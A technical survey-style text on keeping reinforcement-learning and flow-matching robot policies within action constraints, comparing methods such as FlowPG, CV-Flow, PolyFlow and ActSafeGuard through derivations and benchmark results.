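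Even with perfect examples, the flow can't meet the bike-sharing constraint exactly. It maps a five-dimensional cube to a five-dimensional region, but the allocations that total exactly 150 form a four-dimensional slice. Some tolerance is unavoidable, and Brahmanage and colleagues don't count errors of up to 0.1 in the total as violations.

### The gradient through the frozen flow

To improve the policy network, DDPG needs the slope of the critic's estimate with respect to the latent action z. The chain rule gives

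J(z)ᵀ ∇ₐQ(s, a), evaluated at a = f(z, s),

which has the same form as for a projection layer, except that J is now the Jacobian of the flow. Each coupling layer has ones and values of exp(−k) on its diagonal. These are never zero, so J is invertible, and the gradient can vanish only where the critic's own gradient does. It can still become very small where the flow squeezes its input hard.

When the flow's output breaks the constraint, FlowPG projects it onto the allowed set before executing it. The critic learns from the projected action, while the actor follows the critic's gradient at the action before projection. The weak DDPG baseline in Kasaura and colleagues' benchmark had the same mismatch, but in FlowPG it matters only when the flow's output falls outside the allowed set.

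### Accuracy and coverage on five tasks

To measure accuracy, Brahmanage and colleagues passed 100,000 random latent points through each trained flow and checked whether the outputs were allowed actions. To measure coverage, they used the flow's inverse to map actions known to be allowed back to latent space, then counted how many landed inside the square.

| | Accuracy | Coverage | Time to train the flow |
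|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 99.98% | 97.85% | about 10 minutes |
| Half Cheetah | 97.25% | 78.01% | about 2 hours |
| Hopper | 87.89% | 81.61% | about 1 hour |
| Walker | 86.58% | 83.58% | about 2 hours |
| Bike sharing | 85.56% | 82.35% | about 1 hour |

A flow can improve its accuracy or its coverage while making the other worse. If it shrinks its range towards the middle of the allowed set, accuracy rises and coverage falls. The Half Cheetah flow seems to have done this to some extent, since it rarely leaves the allowed set but misses 22% of it.

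Low coverage is harder to notice than low accuracy. An engineer can count the corrections triggered by forbidden outputs, but there is no similar count for allowed actions that the flow can't produce. If the best action is among the missing ones, the policy uses a worse one without breaking a constraint. Low coverage is even harder to detect in generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, which have no inverse from which to compute it. On Reacher, the adversarial network reached 98% accuracy and the autoencoder 83%, but plots of both models' outputs showed gaps inside the disc.

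With ten training runs per task, FlowPG had higher returns than Lin and colleagues' Frank-Wolfe method on Reacher and bike sharing, and similar returns on the other three tasks. It also trained two to three times as fast, because it doesn't solve an optimisation problem at every update. DDPG with a plain projection trained faster than both but had lower returns. FlowPG had the fewest constraint violations before correction on every task except Walker, and on Reacher and Half Cheetah it cut them roughly tenfold.

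The comparison leaves out the gauge map, a formula that would reach full accuracy and coverage in all four robot tasks without any training, because each allowed set is convex and has zero torque in its interior. A learned flow is more useful for sets without such a formula. The flow's recipe is also easy to reuse. *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026) uses the same six frozen layers and sampling method to keep states and actions translated from one task within the range another task allows.

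### What 97.25% accuracy means over 1,000 steps

Suppose a Half Cheetah policy takes 1,000 steps, and each latent action is an independent random draw from the square. The flow would produce 1,000 × 0.0275 = 27.5 forbidden proposals on average. The chance of it producing none is 0.9725¹⁰⁰⁰, less than one in a trillion. Even on Reacher, where accuracy is 99.98%, the chance of at least one forbidden proposal in 1,000 steps is about 18%.

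A real policy repeatedly chooses the latent actions that earn the most reward instead of drawing them at random. These actions may all be safe, or they may lie in a region where the flow is often wrong. The measured accuracy is an average over latent points and states, so it doesn't show whether the flow is correct at any particular step.

The trained flow on its own is therefore a *probabilistic constraint*. It makes violations unlikely under the test conditions but doesn't rule them out, and more testing can't rule them out either. Even if 100,000 random points produced no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000, at 95% confidence.

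FlowPG's hard guarantee comes from the projection it keeps as a fallback. It checks every proposed action and calls a solver if the action violates the constraint. The robot therefore still needs an onboard solver and must be able to wait for it to finish. An accurate flow makes solver calls rarer but does not speed up the steps that still need one.

### Training the flow on violations

CV-Flow, the 2025 method from Brahmanage and colleagues, needs no examples of allowed actions. It needs only a function v(s, a) that measures by how much an action breaks the constraints, and that is zero when the action is allowed. The method defines a target distribution

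p(a|s) = exp(−λ v(s, a)) / M(s),

where M(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. The density is the same for every allowed action and falls off quickly outside the set. The authors set λ to 1,000 in all their experiments.

Training makes the flow's distribution q resemble p by minimising the *reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

KL(q‖p) = E[log q(a|s) − log p(a|s)],

where E is an average over actions that the flow itself produces. To draw such an action, take z from a simple distribution with density q₀ and set a = f(z, s). The change-of-variables formula and the definition of p then give

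log q(a|s) = log q₀(z) − log|det J|,
log p(a|s) = −λ v(s, a) − log M(s).

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves four terms. Two of them, log q₀(z) and log M(s), don't depend on the flow's weights, so training can ignore them. The loss that remains is

E[λ v(s, f(z, s)) − log|det J|].

The violation term pulls the flow's outputs into the allowed set, but a flow could satisfy it by mapping every output into one tiny allowed region. The determinant term counters this by rewarding the flow for spreading its outputs over as much volume as possible. Without the violation term, the outputs would expand without limit. Together, the two terms push the flow to fill the allowed set and stop near its edge.

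A one-dimensional example shows where it stops. Let the allowed set be the interval from −1 to 1, let z be uniform on the same interval, and let the flow be f(z) = cz with c as its only weight. While c is below 1, nothing breaks the constraint and the loss is −log c, so training increases c. Above 1, the average violation is (c − 1)²/(2c), and the loss is smallest at

c = 1/λ + √(1 + 1/λ²).

The best value of c is 1.105 for λ = 10, which puts 9.5% of the outputs outside the interval. For λ = 1,000 it is 1.001, and 0.1% fall outside. The best value is always slightly above 1 because, near the edge, the reward for spreading outweighs the penalty for a tiny violation.

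The target distribution also gives some probability to disallowed actions, so even a perfectly trained CV-Flow would still need its fallback projection. On the Reacher disc, with the violation measured as a₁² + a₂² − 0.05, about 2% of the target's probability lies just outside the limit.

FlowPG's likelihood training minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, which heavily penalises a flow that gives an allowed action almost no density and so favours coverage. Reverse training favours accuracy because it penalises outputs where the target density is near zero. When Brahmanage and colleagues compared the two on the same constraints, reverse training had higher accuracy and a higher F1-score, which combines accuracy and coverage.

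### Learning in latent space

CV-Flow's policy uses SAC, and both the actor and the critic work with the latent action z. The replay memory stores z instead of the executed torque, and the critic estimates Q(s, z). SAC therefore treats the flow and the fallback projection as part of the environment and never has to differentiate through them.

The exact log-density for SAC's entropy bonus is log μ(z|s) − log|det J|, where μ is the policy's distribution over latent actions. Computing the determinant at every update would bring the flow back into training. The authors avoid this by assuming that the flow has learned its target, so that q is nearly constant over the allowed set. With a standard Gaussian as the starting distribution, this means that −log|det J| is approximately ‖z‖²/2 plus a constant, and therefore

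log π(a|s) ≈ log μ(z|s) + ‖z‖²/2 + K(s),

where K(s) is the same for every action and drops out of the update.

If μ is a standard Gaussian, the first two terms on the right add up to a constant, so the executed actions are spread evenly over the allowed set. This is as random as a policy can be on that set, and the corrected entropy bonus is largest at this μ. Without the correction, the bonus would keep growing as μ widened and would push latent actions far out into regions where the flow had little training. In the paper's ablation, removing the term ‖z‖²/2 hampered learning in every environment and increased violations in all but one.

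The correction may also explain why a Gaussian works here when it failed for FlowPG, because the correction draws latent actions towards the centre. CV-Flow also clips each coordinate to between −3 and 3.

### Violations before correction

Brahmanage and colleagues tested CV-Flow on eight tasks against four baselines, with ten training runs each. The table shows the percentage of training steps on which the proposed action violated the constraint before correction. The DDPG and SAC baselines project each proposed action onto the allowed set, train their critics on the action as it was before projection, and add a penalty for violations, as in Kasaura and colleagues' benchmark.

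| | DDPG | SAC | Frank-Wolfe | FlowPG | CV-Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, disc | 82.5 | 16.5 | 22.7 | 0.03 | 1.7 |
| Reacher, ring | 98.2 | 97.0 | 95.5 | 24.8 | 0.01 |
| Hopper, power | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 0.25 |
| Hopper, power and torque | 42.4 | 7.8 | 2.1 | 53.9 | 2.4 |
| Hopper, shell | 74.1 | 77.7 | 74.9 | 32.3 | 2.2 |
| Walker, power | 30.6 | 11.7 | 4.5 | 16.4 | 2.4 |
| Walker, power and torque | 84.9 | 20.4 | 3.0 | 47.8 | 1.6 |
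| Half Cheetah, power | 73.6 | 46.7 | 9.7 | 61.1 | 5.0 |

CV-Flow had the lowest rate on six of the eight tasks and came a close second on the other two, with returns similar to those of the DDPG and SAC baselines. On the ring and the shell, which aren't convex, it ran about ten times as fast as the three projection-based methods, because they had to solve a much harder problem at nearly every step. It was at least twice as fast as FlowPG there.

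Part of the lead over FlowPG comes from the switch from DDPG to SAC. A fairer comparison is CV-Flow trained with DDPG, which still cut violations from 47.8% to 1.4% on the Walker with two limits, so the better flow explains nearly all of the improvement there. On Half Cheetah it cut them only to 34.9%, and most of the further drop to 5.0% came with SAC and the latent-space critic.

Even after training, the CV-Flow policy for Half Cheetah broke the limit on 5.3% of steps before correction. Like FlowPG, CV-Flow relies on its fallback projection to make every executed action legal.

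### What a continuous invertible map cannot do

A flow of this kind can't cover an allowed set made of separate pieces without also producing forbidden actions, however long it trains, because a continuous map sends a connected set to a connected set. The motor that stalls at low torque, for example, may use torques from −1 to −0.2 and from 0.2 to 1. If a continuous map from the interval [−1, 1] produces both −0.5 and 0.5, then by the intermediate value theorem it also produces 0, which is forbidden. The flow can either stay within one piece, with full accuracy but at most 50% coverage, or reach both pieces and also produce forbidden torques between them.

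The flow must be very steep across the gap to send few latent actions into it. If latent actions are uniform on [−1, 1] and a share ε of them lands in the gap, the average slope there is 0.4/(2ε). Limiting that share to 1% requires a slope of 20, and limiting it to 0.01% requires a slope of 2,000. At such steep slopes, a tiny change in the latent action flips the torque from one direction to the other.

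Cornish, Caterini and colleagues (2019), in *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows*, prove a general version. They use the *bi-Lipschitz constant* of f, which is the smallest M such that

‖z − z′‖/M ≤ ‖f(z) − f(z′)‖ ≤ M‖z − z′‖

for every pair of points. It limits how much f can stretch or squeeze any distance. If the starting region and the target region differ in their number of pieces or holes, f can approach the target distribution only if M grows without limit. This holds whatever loss the designer uses. A large M also makes the inverse numerically unreliable, and with it the density and the measured coverage. *Variations and Relaxations of Normalizing Flows* (2023) describes the visible symptom as "smearing", in which density leaks into the space between separate parts of the target.

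The two non-convex tasks in the CV-Flow experiments don't test this case, because both allowed sets are connected. The Reacher task allows 0.04 ≤ a₁² + a₂² ≤ 0.05, a thin ring with an inner radius of 0.2 and an outer radius of 0.224. The Hopper task allows 1.4 ≤ a₁² + a₂² + a₃² ≤ 1.5, a thin spherical shell. If each torque must also lie between −1 and 1, the resulting cube cuts six round holes in the shell but leaves it connected.

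A hole in the allowed set is less of a problem than a gap between two pieces. A square can't map exactly onto a ring, but it can map onto a ring with a narrow slit, like the letter C. Every output is then allowed, and coverage approaches 100% as the slit narrows. CV-Flow's violation rate of 0.01% on the ring is therefore consistent with the theorem. However, two almost identical torques on either side of the slit come from opposite ends of latent space, so a policy has to go all the way round the ring to move from one to the other. The experiments don't show how well either flow would work on the motor. FlowPG might not even get suitable training data, since a simulated particle that starts in one piece of the allowed set may never reach the other.

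Several remedies give up some of a flow's advantages. Cornish and colleagues replace the single map with a family of invertible maps and pick one at random for each sample. This can match any target region exactly, but it gives only a bound on the density instead of the exact value. They tested this method on modelling data, not on control.

In *Learning to Generate All Feasible Actions*, Theile, Bernardini and colleagues (2023) use a neural network that doesn't have to be invertible, so it can send several latent points to the same action. They again train it toward a uniform distribution over the allowed set. In simulated robotic grasping, it learned to produce grasps from several separate regions. Because the network has no inverse, they estimate its density from samples by placing a small Gaussian on each one. Without invertibility, the network can cover a set with a hole, just as a strip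 can wrap around a ring and overlap itself. It still can't avoid the gaps between separate regions, because a continuous network maps a connected latent space to a connected set of actions, so some latent points must land in the gaps. Richter and colleagues contrast learned maps, which can handle disconnected sets, with their own exact formula, which can't handle them but enforces the constraints strictly.

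### Discrete actions and rejection

Choosing between separate pieces is a discrete decision, and many allocation problems consist entirely of such decisions. Chen, Karunasena and colleagues (2023) study the placement of emergency vehicles in a city in *Generative Modelling of Stochastic Actions with Arbitrary Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*. In their largest version, three vehicles each go to one of ten districts, which gives 1,000 possible placements. A vehicle can move only to a neighbouring district, and vehicles that work together have to stay close to each other. Checking one placement against such rules is easy, but expressing the rules as inequalities can take exponentially many inequalities.

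Chen and colleagues' policy uses an *Argmax flow*. A continuous flow produces a table of real numbers, with a row for each vehicle and a column for each district, and each vehicle goes to the district with the largest number in its row. Many tables lead to the same placement, so the exact probability of a placement is an integral with no closed form. They compute a lower and an upper bound on the logarithm of this probability and use a weighted average of the two.

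The flow itself knows nothing about the constraint. At each step, the policy draws a batch of placements, discards those that fail the check and executes one of the rest. The executed placements follow the distribution

π′(a|s) = π(a|s)/Z(s),

where Z(s) is the total probability that π gives to allowed placements. The correct gradient for learning is therefore ∇log π(a|s) − ∇log Z(s). This is the discrete counterpart of the correction that Stolz and colleagues make for truncated Gaussians.

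Without the second term, the share of valid placements in each batch dropped rapidly, and the program could crash because none were left. A plausible reason is that lowering the probability of a poor but allowed placement shifts some of that probability to forbidden ones, and the reward never reflects this shift because the policy doesn't execute forbidden placements.

With the correction, the policy never broke a constraint. In the largest version, it checked 64 placements per step, while action masking, the standard alternative, checked all 1,000. It needed more training steps than masking but finished in about a tenth of the time.

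Rejection takes a lot of computation when allowed actions are rare. If 10% of the policy's samples are valid, a batch of 64 will have no valid samples about once every 850 steps. If only 1% are valid, more than half of all batches will have none, and the policy will have to keep sampling.

Rejection also works for continuous actions without a flow. *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* (Hung, Sun and Hsieh, 2025) samples from an ordinary SAC policy until an action passes the check. It records each rejected action as a step that leaves the state unchanged and incurs a penalty, which teaches the policy to propose allowed actions more often. Like the flow methods, it uses projection as a fallback.

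They compared it with FlowPG, using the original code, on eight tasks. Their method's share of allowed proposals matched or exceeded FlowPG's on seven of them. On Half Cheetah, both were at 78%, well below the measured accuracy of FlowPG's flow. Producing a million actions on that task took 57 seconds with rejection, 211 with FlowPG and 212 with a projected DDPG policy. FlowPG is therefore faster than projection-heavy methods in training, but may not be faster on a running robot. Rejection is the simpler choice when the allowed set is easy to check and not too small.

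### Letting a solver choose the discrete action

For larger discrete problems, such as planning a route or choosing which people to test for an infection, random samples would almost never be valid. Kong, Satish and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Spherical Flow Policy for Reinforcement Learning with Combinatorial Actions*, hand the constraint to a combinatorial solver. They write an action as a list of zeros and ones, such as which roads a route uses. The policy outputs a cost vector c with a price for each entry, and the solver returns the cheapest allowed action:

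a = argmin cᵀa′ over all a′ in C(s).

Doubling every entry of c doesn't change which action minimizes the objective, so only the direction of c matters, and the policy only needs to output vectors of length 1, which form a sphere. A flow on the sphere starts from a random direction and moves it along a learned velocity field to produce c.

Every executed action is allowed, provided that the solver works correctly and C(s) isn't empty. The policy can also select any allowed action by setting the solver's objective coefficients to −1 where the action has a one and +1 where it has a zero. Every other list of zeros and ones then gives a higher value of the objective, which the solver minimizes. Kong and colleagues prove that the policy can give the allowed actions any probabilities by choosing how often it outputs each of these coefficient vectors. This works even though the allowed actions are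 separate points, because the solver's output can jump from one to another.

Those jumps cause a problem that projection also has. A whole region of directions leads to the same action, so the true value of a direction is flat within each region and changes abruptly at the borders. Kong and colleagues smooth the value by adding a small random rotation to c before calling the solver, and they train the critic on the average. Too little smoothing makes learning unstable, and too much blurs the differences between good and bad actions. To update the policy, they sample many directions, give more weight to those with high estimated value, and refit the flow to the weighted sample, without using the critic's slope. Since the critic works on directions, this requires no extra solver calls. One policy update took less than a second, compared with about six minutes for a critic that needed the solver's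 output.

The method had the highest reward on all four benchmark tasks (scheduling, routing, assignment and intervention). Its average was 27.6, which is 20.6% above the 22.9 of the strongest single baseline. The lead is about 13% when compared with the best baseline on each task. Training took 1.3 hours on average, compared with 3.9 for the strongest single baseline. In simulations on four real sexual-contact networks, the method found more infections than that baseline for a given number of tests on two networks, matched it on a third and was ahead only early on in the fourth.

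The solver still has to run each time the policy acts, which Kong and colleagues name as a limitation. For large routing or scheduling problems, a single call can take far longer than a pass through a neural network.

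## Flow-matching policies trained with the constraint inside

Kong and colleagues' policy moves a random direction along a learned velocity field. Many large robot policies similarly produce an action by starting from random noise and moving it in small steps. *Flow matching*, the usual way to train them, teaches them to imitate recorded demonstrations without a reward, but it doesn't by itself keep the actions within a robot's limits.

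### From noise to an action

Training draws a noise sample x₀ and a demonstrated action x₁, and joins them with a straight line:

x_τ = (1 − τ)x₀ + τx₁.

Here τ runs from 0 to 1 and has nothing to do with the robot's own clock. A point moving along this line at constant speed has velocity x₁ − x₀. The network v receives the point, τ and the robot's state s, and training minimises

E‖v(x_τ, τ, s) − (x₁ − x₀)‖².

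If x₀ = −0.2 and x₁ = 0.8, the point is at 0.3 when τ = 0.5, and the network should output 1. Lines from many other pairs also pass through 0.3 at that moment, so the best the network can do is to output their average velocity. Since x₁ − x₀ = (x₁ − x_τ)/(1 − τ), this average is

v*(x, τ) = (m − x)/(1 − τ),

where m is the average of the demonstrated actions whose lines pass through x at time τ.

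To act, the policy draws fresh noise and repeats x ← x + v/N for N steps. With infinitely small steps, the point would follow a differential equation. Two solutions of such an equation never meet if v is smooth enough, so the map from noise to action is invertible. It is a *continuous normalizing flow*, and its density follows from an integral in place of the log-determinants:

log q(a) = log p(x₀) − ∫ div v dτ.

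The divergence, div v, measures how fast the velocity field spreads nearby points apart. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reflected Flow Matching* that training such a flow by maximum likelihood requires simulating the equation, which takes a lot of computation. Flow matching avoids this because it only compares velocities at single points.

The robot model in *π0.5* (2025) takes camera images and a written instruction, and a smaller network inside it, the "action expert", generates the next 50 actions as one *action chunk*. Its predecessor, *π0* (2024), used flow matching because it is precise and can represent several distinct ways of doing a task. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network trained with squared error to predict a single action will steer into the obstacle. A flow-matching policy can map some noise samples to the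 left path and others to the right. Running the action expert again at every flow-matching step slows it down, and *π0* takes ten steps. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) replaces the Gaussian noise with a starting point built from recently executed actions.

### How samples leave the allowed set

In *PolyFlow*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) attribute constraint violations to the network's error in fitting the ideal velocity and to the error from following the ideal path in a finite number of steps.

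For convex sets, the formula for v* shows that the fitting error matters more. A step of length h moves x to

(1 − h/(1 − τ)) x + (h/(1 − τ)) m,

which lies between x and m. The last step has h = 1 − τ and lands exactly on m. If every demonstrated action is allowed and the set is convex, their average m is allowed too. A perfect network would therefore finish inside the set even with a single step.

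If the allowed set is not convex, coarse steps can break the constraint on their own. Suppose half the demonstrations for the motor that stalls at low torque are at −0.6 and half are at 0.6. The initial noise is unrelated to which demonstration the sample should follow, so m = 0 at the start, and a single step lands on the forbidden torque 0. With more steps, the sample can move toward one side.

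Trained networks can generate samples outside a convex set even when all the training data lie inside it. Xie and colleagues trained ordinary flow matching on data inside a ten-dimensional cube and a ten-dimensional simplex (non-negative coordinates that sum to at most 1). Even with 300 network evaluations per sample, 2.7% of samples fell outside the cube and 8.6% outside the simplex. Starting from noise inside the set reduced these rates to 0.9% and 3.4%.

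### Changing coordinates

One strategy is to train the flow in a space where the constraint is easier to handle. Gauge Flow Matching, by Li and colleagues, uses the gauge map to turn a bounded convex set into the unit ball, runs flow matching there, and maps the result back. The flow can still leave the ball, so the method needs a reflection or projection during sampling. Both take much less computation on a ball than on a set with many faces.

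Mirror flow matching stretches the allowed set over the whole space, where there is no boundary left to cross. The classical way to do this is a logarithmic barrier. On the interval from −1 to 1, it sends x to

z = 1/(1 − x) − 1/(1 + x),

which grows without limit near either end. However, it sends 0.99 to 99.5 and 0.9999 to about 10,000, so a few demonstrations near the edge can dominate training. Guan, Balasubramanian and Ma (2025), in *Mirror Flow Matching with Heavy-Tailed Priors for Generative Modeling on Convex Domains*, use a gentler map, which on this interval is

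z = (1 − x)^(−κ) − (1 + x)^(−κ) + x.

With κ = 0.3, the map sends 0.99 to 4.2 and 0.9999 to 16. The method also replaces the Gaussian noise with a Student-t distribution, which produces extreme values more often and so matches the stretched data better. The inverse map generally has no closed form, so computing it requires a numerical solver.

Guan and colleagues compared these methods on a ten-dimensional set with 30 linear constraints. All samples from mirror flow matching satisfied the constraints, as did all samples from the gauge method with reflection in the ball. Without reflection, only 90.7% of the gauge method's samples did, so the change of coordinates isn't enough by itself. This test used synthetic data and their other experiments generated images, so the results don't show how well mirror maps work for control.

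### Keeping every step inside

The alternative is to leave the coordinates unchanged and correct each sampling step. Xie and colleagues do this by reflection. When a step would cross the boundary, the point bounces off it and travels the remaining distance in the reflected direction. On the interval from −1 to 1, a step of 0.5 from 0.8 would end at 1.3, so the point bounces back to 0.7. In their tests, no samples broke a constraint. Guan and colleagues measured 98.3% constraint satisfaction for the same method on their 30 constraints. Exact reflection keeps every point inside the allowed region, so the 1.7% shortfall probably comes from rounding or from the implementation.

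PolyFlow never takes a step that reaches past the boundary. One part of its network outputs a direction d, and a formula finds the point z where a ray from x in that direction leaves the allowed set. Another part outputs a fraction γ between 0 and 1, and the new point is

x + γ(z − x).

This point lies on the segment between two allowed points, so it is allowed if the set is convex. For example, moving up from 0.8 with z = 1 and γ = 0.25 gives 0.85. The starting noise must also be allowed, so PolyFlow draws it from the largest ball that fits inside the set, which it finds with a linear program. If the constraints are fixed, it solves this program only once.

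In a maze task with ten sampling steps, all of PolyFlow's paths satisfied the constraints, compared with 84.5% for ordinary flow matching. The faster version of PolyFlow took 0.58 seconds, compared with 0.32 for ordinary flow matching. A baseline that projected after each step produced no safe paths. That comparison is hard to trust, because it is a strange result for a method that moves every forbidden point back inside the allowed region.

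Ma and colleagues also tested PolyFlow on simulated walking robots. On Half Cheetah, where the constraint applied to the actions, ordinary flow matching never produced a fully compliant trajectory and had an average return of 724. PolyFlow always complied and had an average return of 2,977, although it matched the demonstrations less closely than the other constrained methods did. Ma and colleagues suggest that the constraint steers the policy away from unsafe, low-return behaviour in the data. On Hopper and Walker, the constraint applied to the states that the policy predicted. These predictions always complied, but the robot still broke the limits at times because its actual states differed from the predicted ones.

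### ActSafeGuard

PolyFlow adds a step-size output and a constraint encoder to the network, which makes it awkward to attach to a large pretrained policy. *ActSafeGuard* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026), from the same group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, removes both. Its layer has no weights and takes the step d = v/N directly from the policy's velocity.

The allowed set is a polytope, {x : aᵢᵀx ≤ bᵢ for every i}, which can change with the robot's state. *Ray shooting* computes how many times the step d would fit before the point reaches the nearest face:

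α = min (bᵢ − aᵢᵀx)/(aᵢᵀd), over the constraints with aᵢᵀd > 0.

The numerator is the room left under constraint i, and the denominator is how much of it one step uses up. Constraints with aᵢᵀd ≤ 0 don't matter because the step isn't moving towards them. The layer then takes the step

Δ = min(1, α) d.

On the interval from −1 to 1, a proposed step of 0.5 from 0.8 has α = (1 − 0.8)/0.5 = 0.4. The layer shortens the step to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the point stops at 1. A proposed step of 0.1 from the same point has α = 2, so the layer leaves it unchanged.

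The final action is guaranteed to be allowed if the initial noise is. When x is allowed, so is the point x + αd where the ray meets the boundary. The new point lies on the segment between them, so by convexity it is allowed too, and the same argument applies to every later step. The guarantee doesn't hold for noise that starts outside the interval. From 1.2, for example, a step of −0.05 heads back towards the interval, so the formula doesn't change it, and the point ends at 1.15, which is still outside.

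Shortening a step differs from projecting its endpoint. Suppose two joints are each limited to the range from −1 to 1, the current point is (0.8, 0) and the step is (0.5, 0.3). Projection would return (1, 0.3). ActSafeGuard scales both coordinates of the step by 0.4 and returns (1, 0.12), so the first joint's limit also reduces the second joint's movement. If the next step still points outwards in the first coordinate, the scaling factor α is zero and neither joint moves, so the policy has to learn to stop trying to move past the limit.

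### The gradient along the boundary

ActSafeGuard runs during training as well as in use. The loss compares the shortened step Δ with the demonstrated step (x₁ − x₀)/N, so the training signal has to pass back through the scaling. When a single constraint with normal vector a limits the step, the Jacobian of Δ with respect to d is

α(I − d aᵀ/(aᵀd)).

Multiplying this matrix by d gives zero, so lengthening the proposed step does not move the endpoint. Multiplying it by aᵀ from the left also gives zero, so no small change in d can push the endpoint through the face. The remaining changes slide the endpoint along the face.

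In the two-joint example, suppose the demonstrated step is (0.1, 0.3). The shortened step is (0.2, 0.12), and the gradient of the squared error with respect to d is (0.086, −0.144). Gradient descent therefore lowers the first coordinate of d and raises the second, so the step points less toward the limit and more along it.

Training with the constraint inside the policy doesn't by itself prevent the vanishing gradient that occurs with projection layers. Consider a single coordinate with an upper limit of 1, where there is no face to slide along. From 0.8, every proposed step longer than 0.2 is shortened to 0.2. If the demonstrated step is 0.1, the error is 0.1 but the gradient is zero. PolyFlow avoids this problem because it learns the fraction γ separately.

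ActSafeGuard also loses the exact density of a normalizing flow. If the proposed step is 0.5 at both 0.6 and 0.8, both points end at 1, so the map isn't invertible. Training by imitation doesn't need the density, but SAC does, so it would have the same problem as with projection.

### Four manipulation tasks

Ma and colleagues tested ActSafeGuard on a simulated robot with two six-joint arms. The tasks were lifting a pot, placing a shoe, hanging a mug and placing an empty cup. They fine-tuned two pretrained policies, π0.5 and Fast-WAM, on 300 demonstrations per task. Fast-WAM also learns to predict future video frames. One set of experiments limited joint positions, and the other also limited how far each joint could move per control step.

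Without a safeguard, π0.5 kept all 12 arm joints within their position limits on 51% of steps on average, and Fast-WAM on 23%, even though every demonstration satisfied the limits. This is partly because there are so many joints. If each joint independently stayed within its limits 95% of the time, all 12 would do so only 54% of the time.

The low percentages partly reflect how Ma and colleagues chose the limits. They took the smallest and largest joint positions in the demonstrations, and tightened them where they exceeded the manufacturer's recommended range. Moving outside the demonstrated range isn't necessarily dangerous. On the shoe task, Fast-WAM stayed within its position limits on only 6% of steps but still succeeded in 93% of episodes. Limits chosen this way can also be too loose. One joint in the shoe task has a speed limit of 3.98 radians (228 degrees) per control step, probably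 because of an odd jump in the data. The other joints' limits are at most about 0.33 radians per step.

ActSafeGuard kept 100% of steps within the limits, as did every other safeguard tested. The construction guarantees this, so how often the robot still completed its task is more informative. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over the four tasks. Projection corrects every sampling step, while truncation clips the finished chunk, and neither is used in training.

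| | π0.5, position | π0.5, position and speed | Fast-WAM, position | Fast-WAM, position and speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 75.25 | 75.25 | 83.25 | 83.25 |
| Projection | 74.75 | 76.25 | 76.25 | 75.50 |
| Truncation | 77.25 | 76.75 | 79.50 | 81.75 |
| Gauge Flow Matching | 75.00 | not tested | 77.25 | not tested |
| ActSafeGuard | 80.25 | 81.50 | 82.00 | 83.00 |

ActSafeGuard had the highest average of the four safeguards in every column. It beat the unprotected π0.5 by five or six points and came within about one point of the unprotected Fast-WAM. (The paper's appendix swaps the two Fast-WAM columns, but ActSafeGuard leads the other safeguards either way.)

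Each average covers 400 test episodes, so the difference between two averages has a standard error of about two points. The lead over truncation ranges from 1.25 to 4.75 points, so some of it may be chance. Truncation is also far simpler, and a team that only needs joint limits could reasonably try it first.

Ma and colleagues left Gauge Flow Matching out of the speed-limit experiments because it needs a fixed allowed set, and the set that speed limits allow changes as the robot moves. This requirement comes from how they used the method, since Tabas and Zhang's gauge map for the power grid changed with the state.

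In an ablation, Ma and colleagues blocked the gradient through the scaling factor during training but kept the safeguard in place, so every step still satisfied the limits. On the shoe task with speed limits, π0.5's success rate fell from 98% to 3%. On the cup task with position limits alone, it fell only from 97% to 95%. Training with the safeguard on therefore doesn't help by itself if the policy can't learn how its output affects the correction.

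They also ran π0.5 on a physical robot, with five trials per task. ActSafeGuard succeeded in all ten trials and the unprotected policy in nine. In one task, the robot guided a ball along a track while its gripper had to stay inside an L-shaped corridor, which isn't convex. Ray shooting still works there if it finds the *first* point where the ray leaves the corridor. But a straight training line between two allowed points can cut across the corner, so the policy learns from steps that the safeguard doesn't allow.

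### Learning from yes-or-no answers

ActSafeGuard needs a formula for the boundary of the allowed set. For an arm among obstacles, there is rarely such a formula for the set of collision-free joint angles, although a collision checker can test whether a given pose is allowed. An earlier method, *Constraint-Aware Flow Matching via Randomized Exploration*, can learn from this yes-or-no test, but it makes violations unlikely without ruling them out.

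*Learning Safe Flow-Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, October 2026) combines the test with ActSafeGuard's shortened steps. The policy checks several evenly spaced points along the proposed step. If one is forbidden, it repeatedly halves the gap between that point and the last allowed one. In the interval example, the policy checks each quarter of the 0.5 step from 0.8 and finds that 0.925 is allowed and 1.05 isn't. The next midpoints are 0.9875, which is allowed, and 1.019, which isn't. The search closes in on 1 and returns the last allowed point.

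The gradient formula also needs the boundary's normal vector a. During training, the method estimates it by testing pairs of points on opposite sides of a point near the boundary. For each pair in which only one point is allowed, it takes the direction towards the forbidden point, and the sum of these directions approximates the outward normal.

The only test was a simulated task in which an arm moves one bottle past another, with 30 episodes per method. An episode counted as a success if the arm completed the task.

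| | Successes | Steps allowed | Time per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, Gaussian noise | 13 of 30 | 78.25% | 0.07 s |
| π0.5, noise near the current pose | 0 of 30 | 94.12% | 0.08 s |
| Safeguard, gradient blocked | 8 of 30 | 100% | 1.81 s |
| Full safeguard | 11 of 30 | 100% | 1.35 s |

The differences between 13 and 11 successes and between 11 and 8 could easily be due to chance. The increase in computation time is clearer. The full method takes about 19 times as long as the ordinary policy, which is a long delay for a robot that has to react to a moving object.

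The 100% figure depends on the checker being correct. In this experiment, the checker read the exact positions of the objects from the simulator and approximated the arm's links with spheres. A real robot would have to estimate those positions from its cameras, and the checker would not detect a collision with an obstacle that the robot failed to see.

The guarantee also covers only the poses that the policy tests, not the movement between them. Two consecutive poses in the finished chunk can both be collision-free and still have an obstacle between them, so a designer would need closely spaced poses, a safety margin around obstacles or a checker that tests the whole movement. Skipping over a thin obstacle while generating an action does no harm in itself, because the robot never executes those intermediate points.

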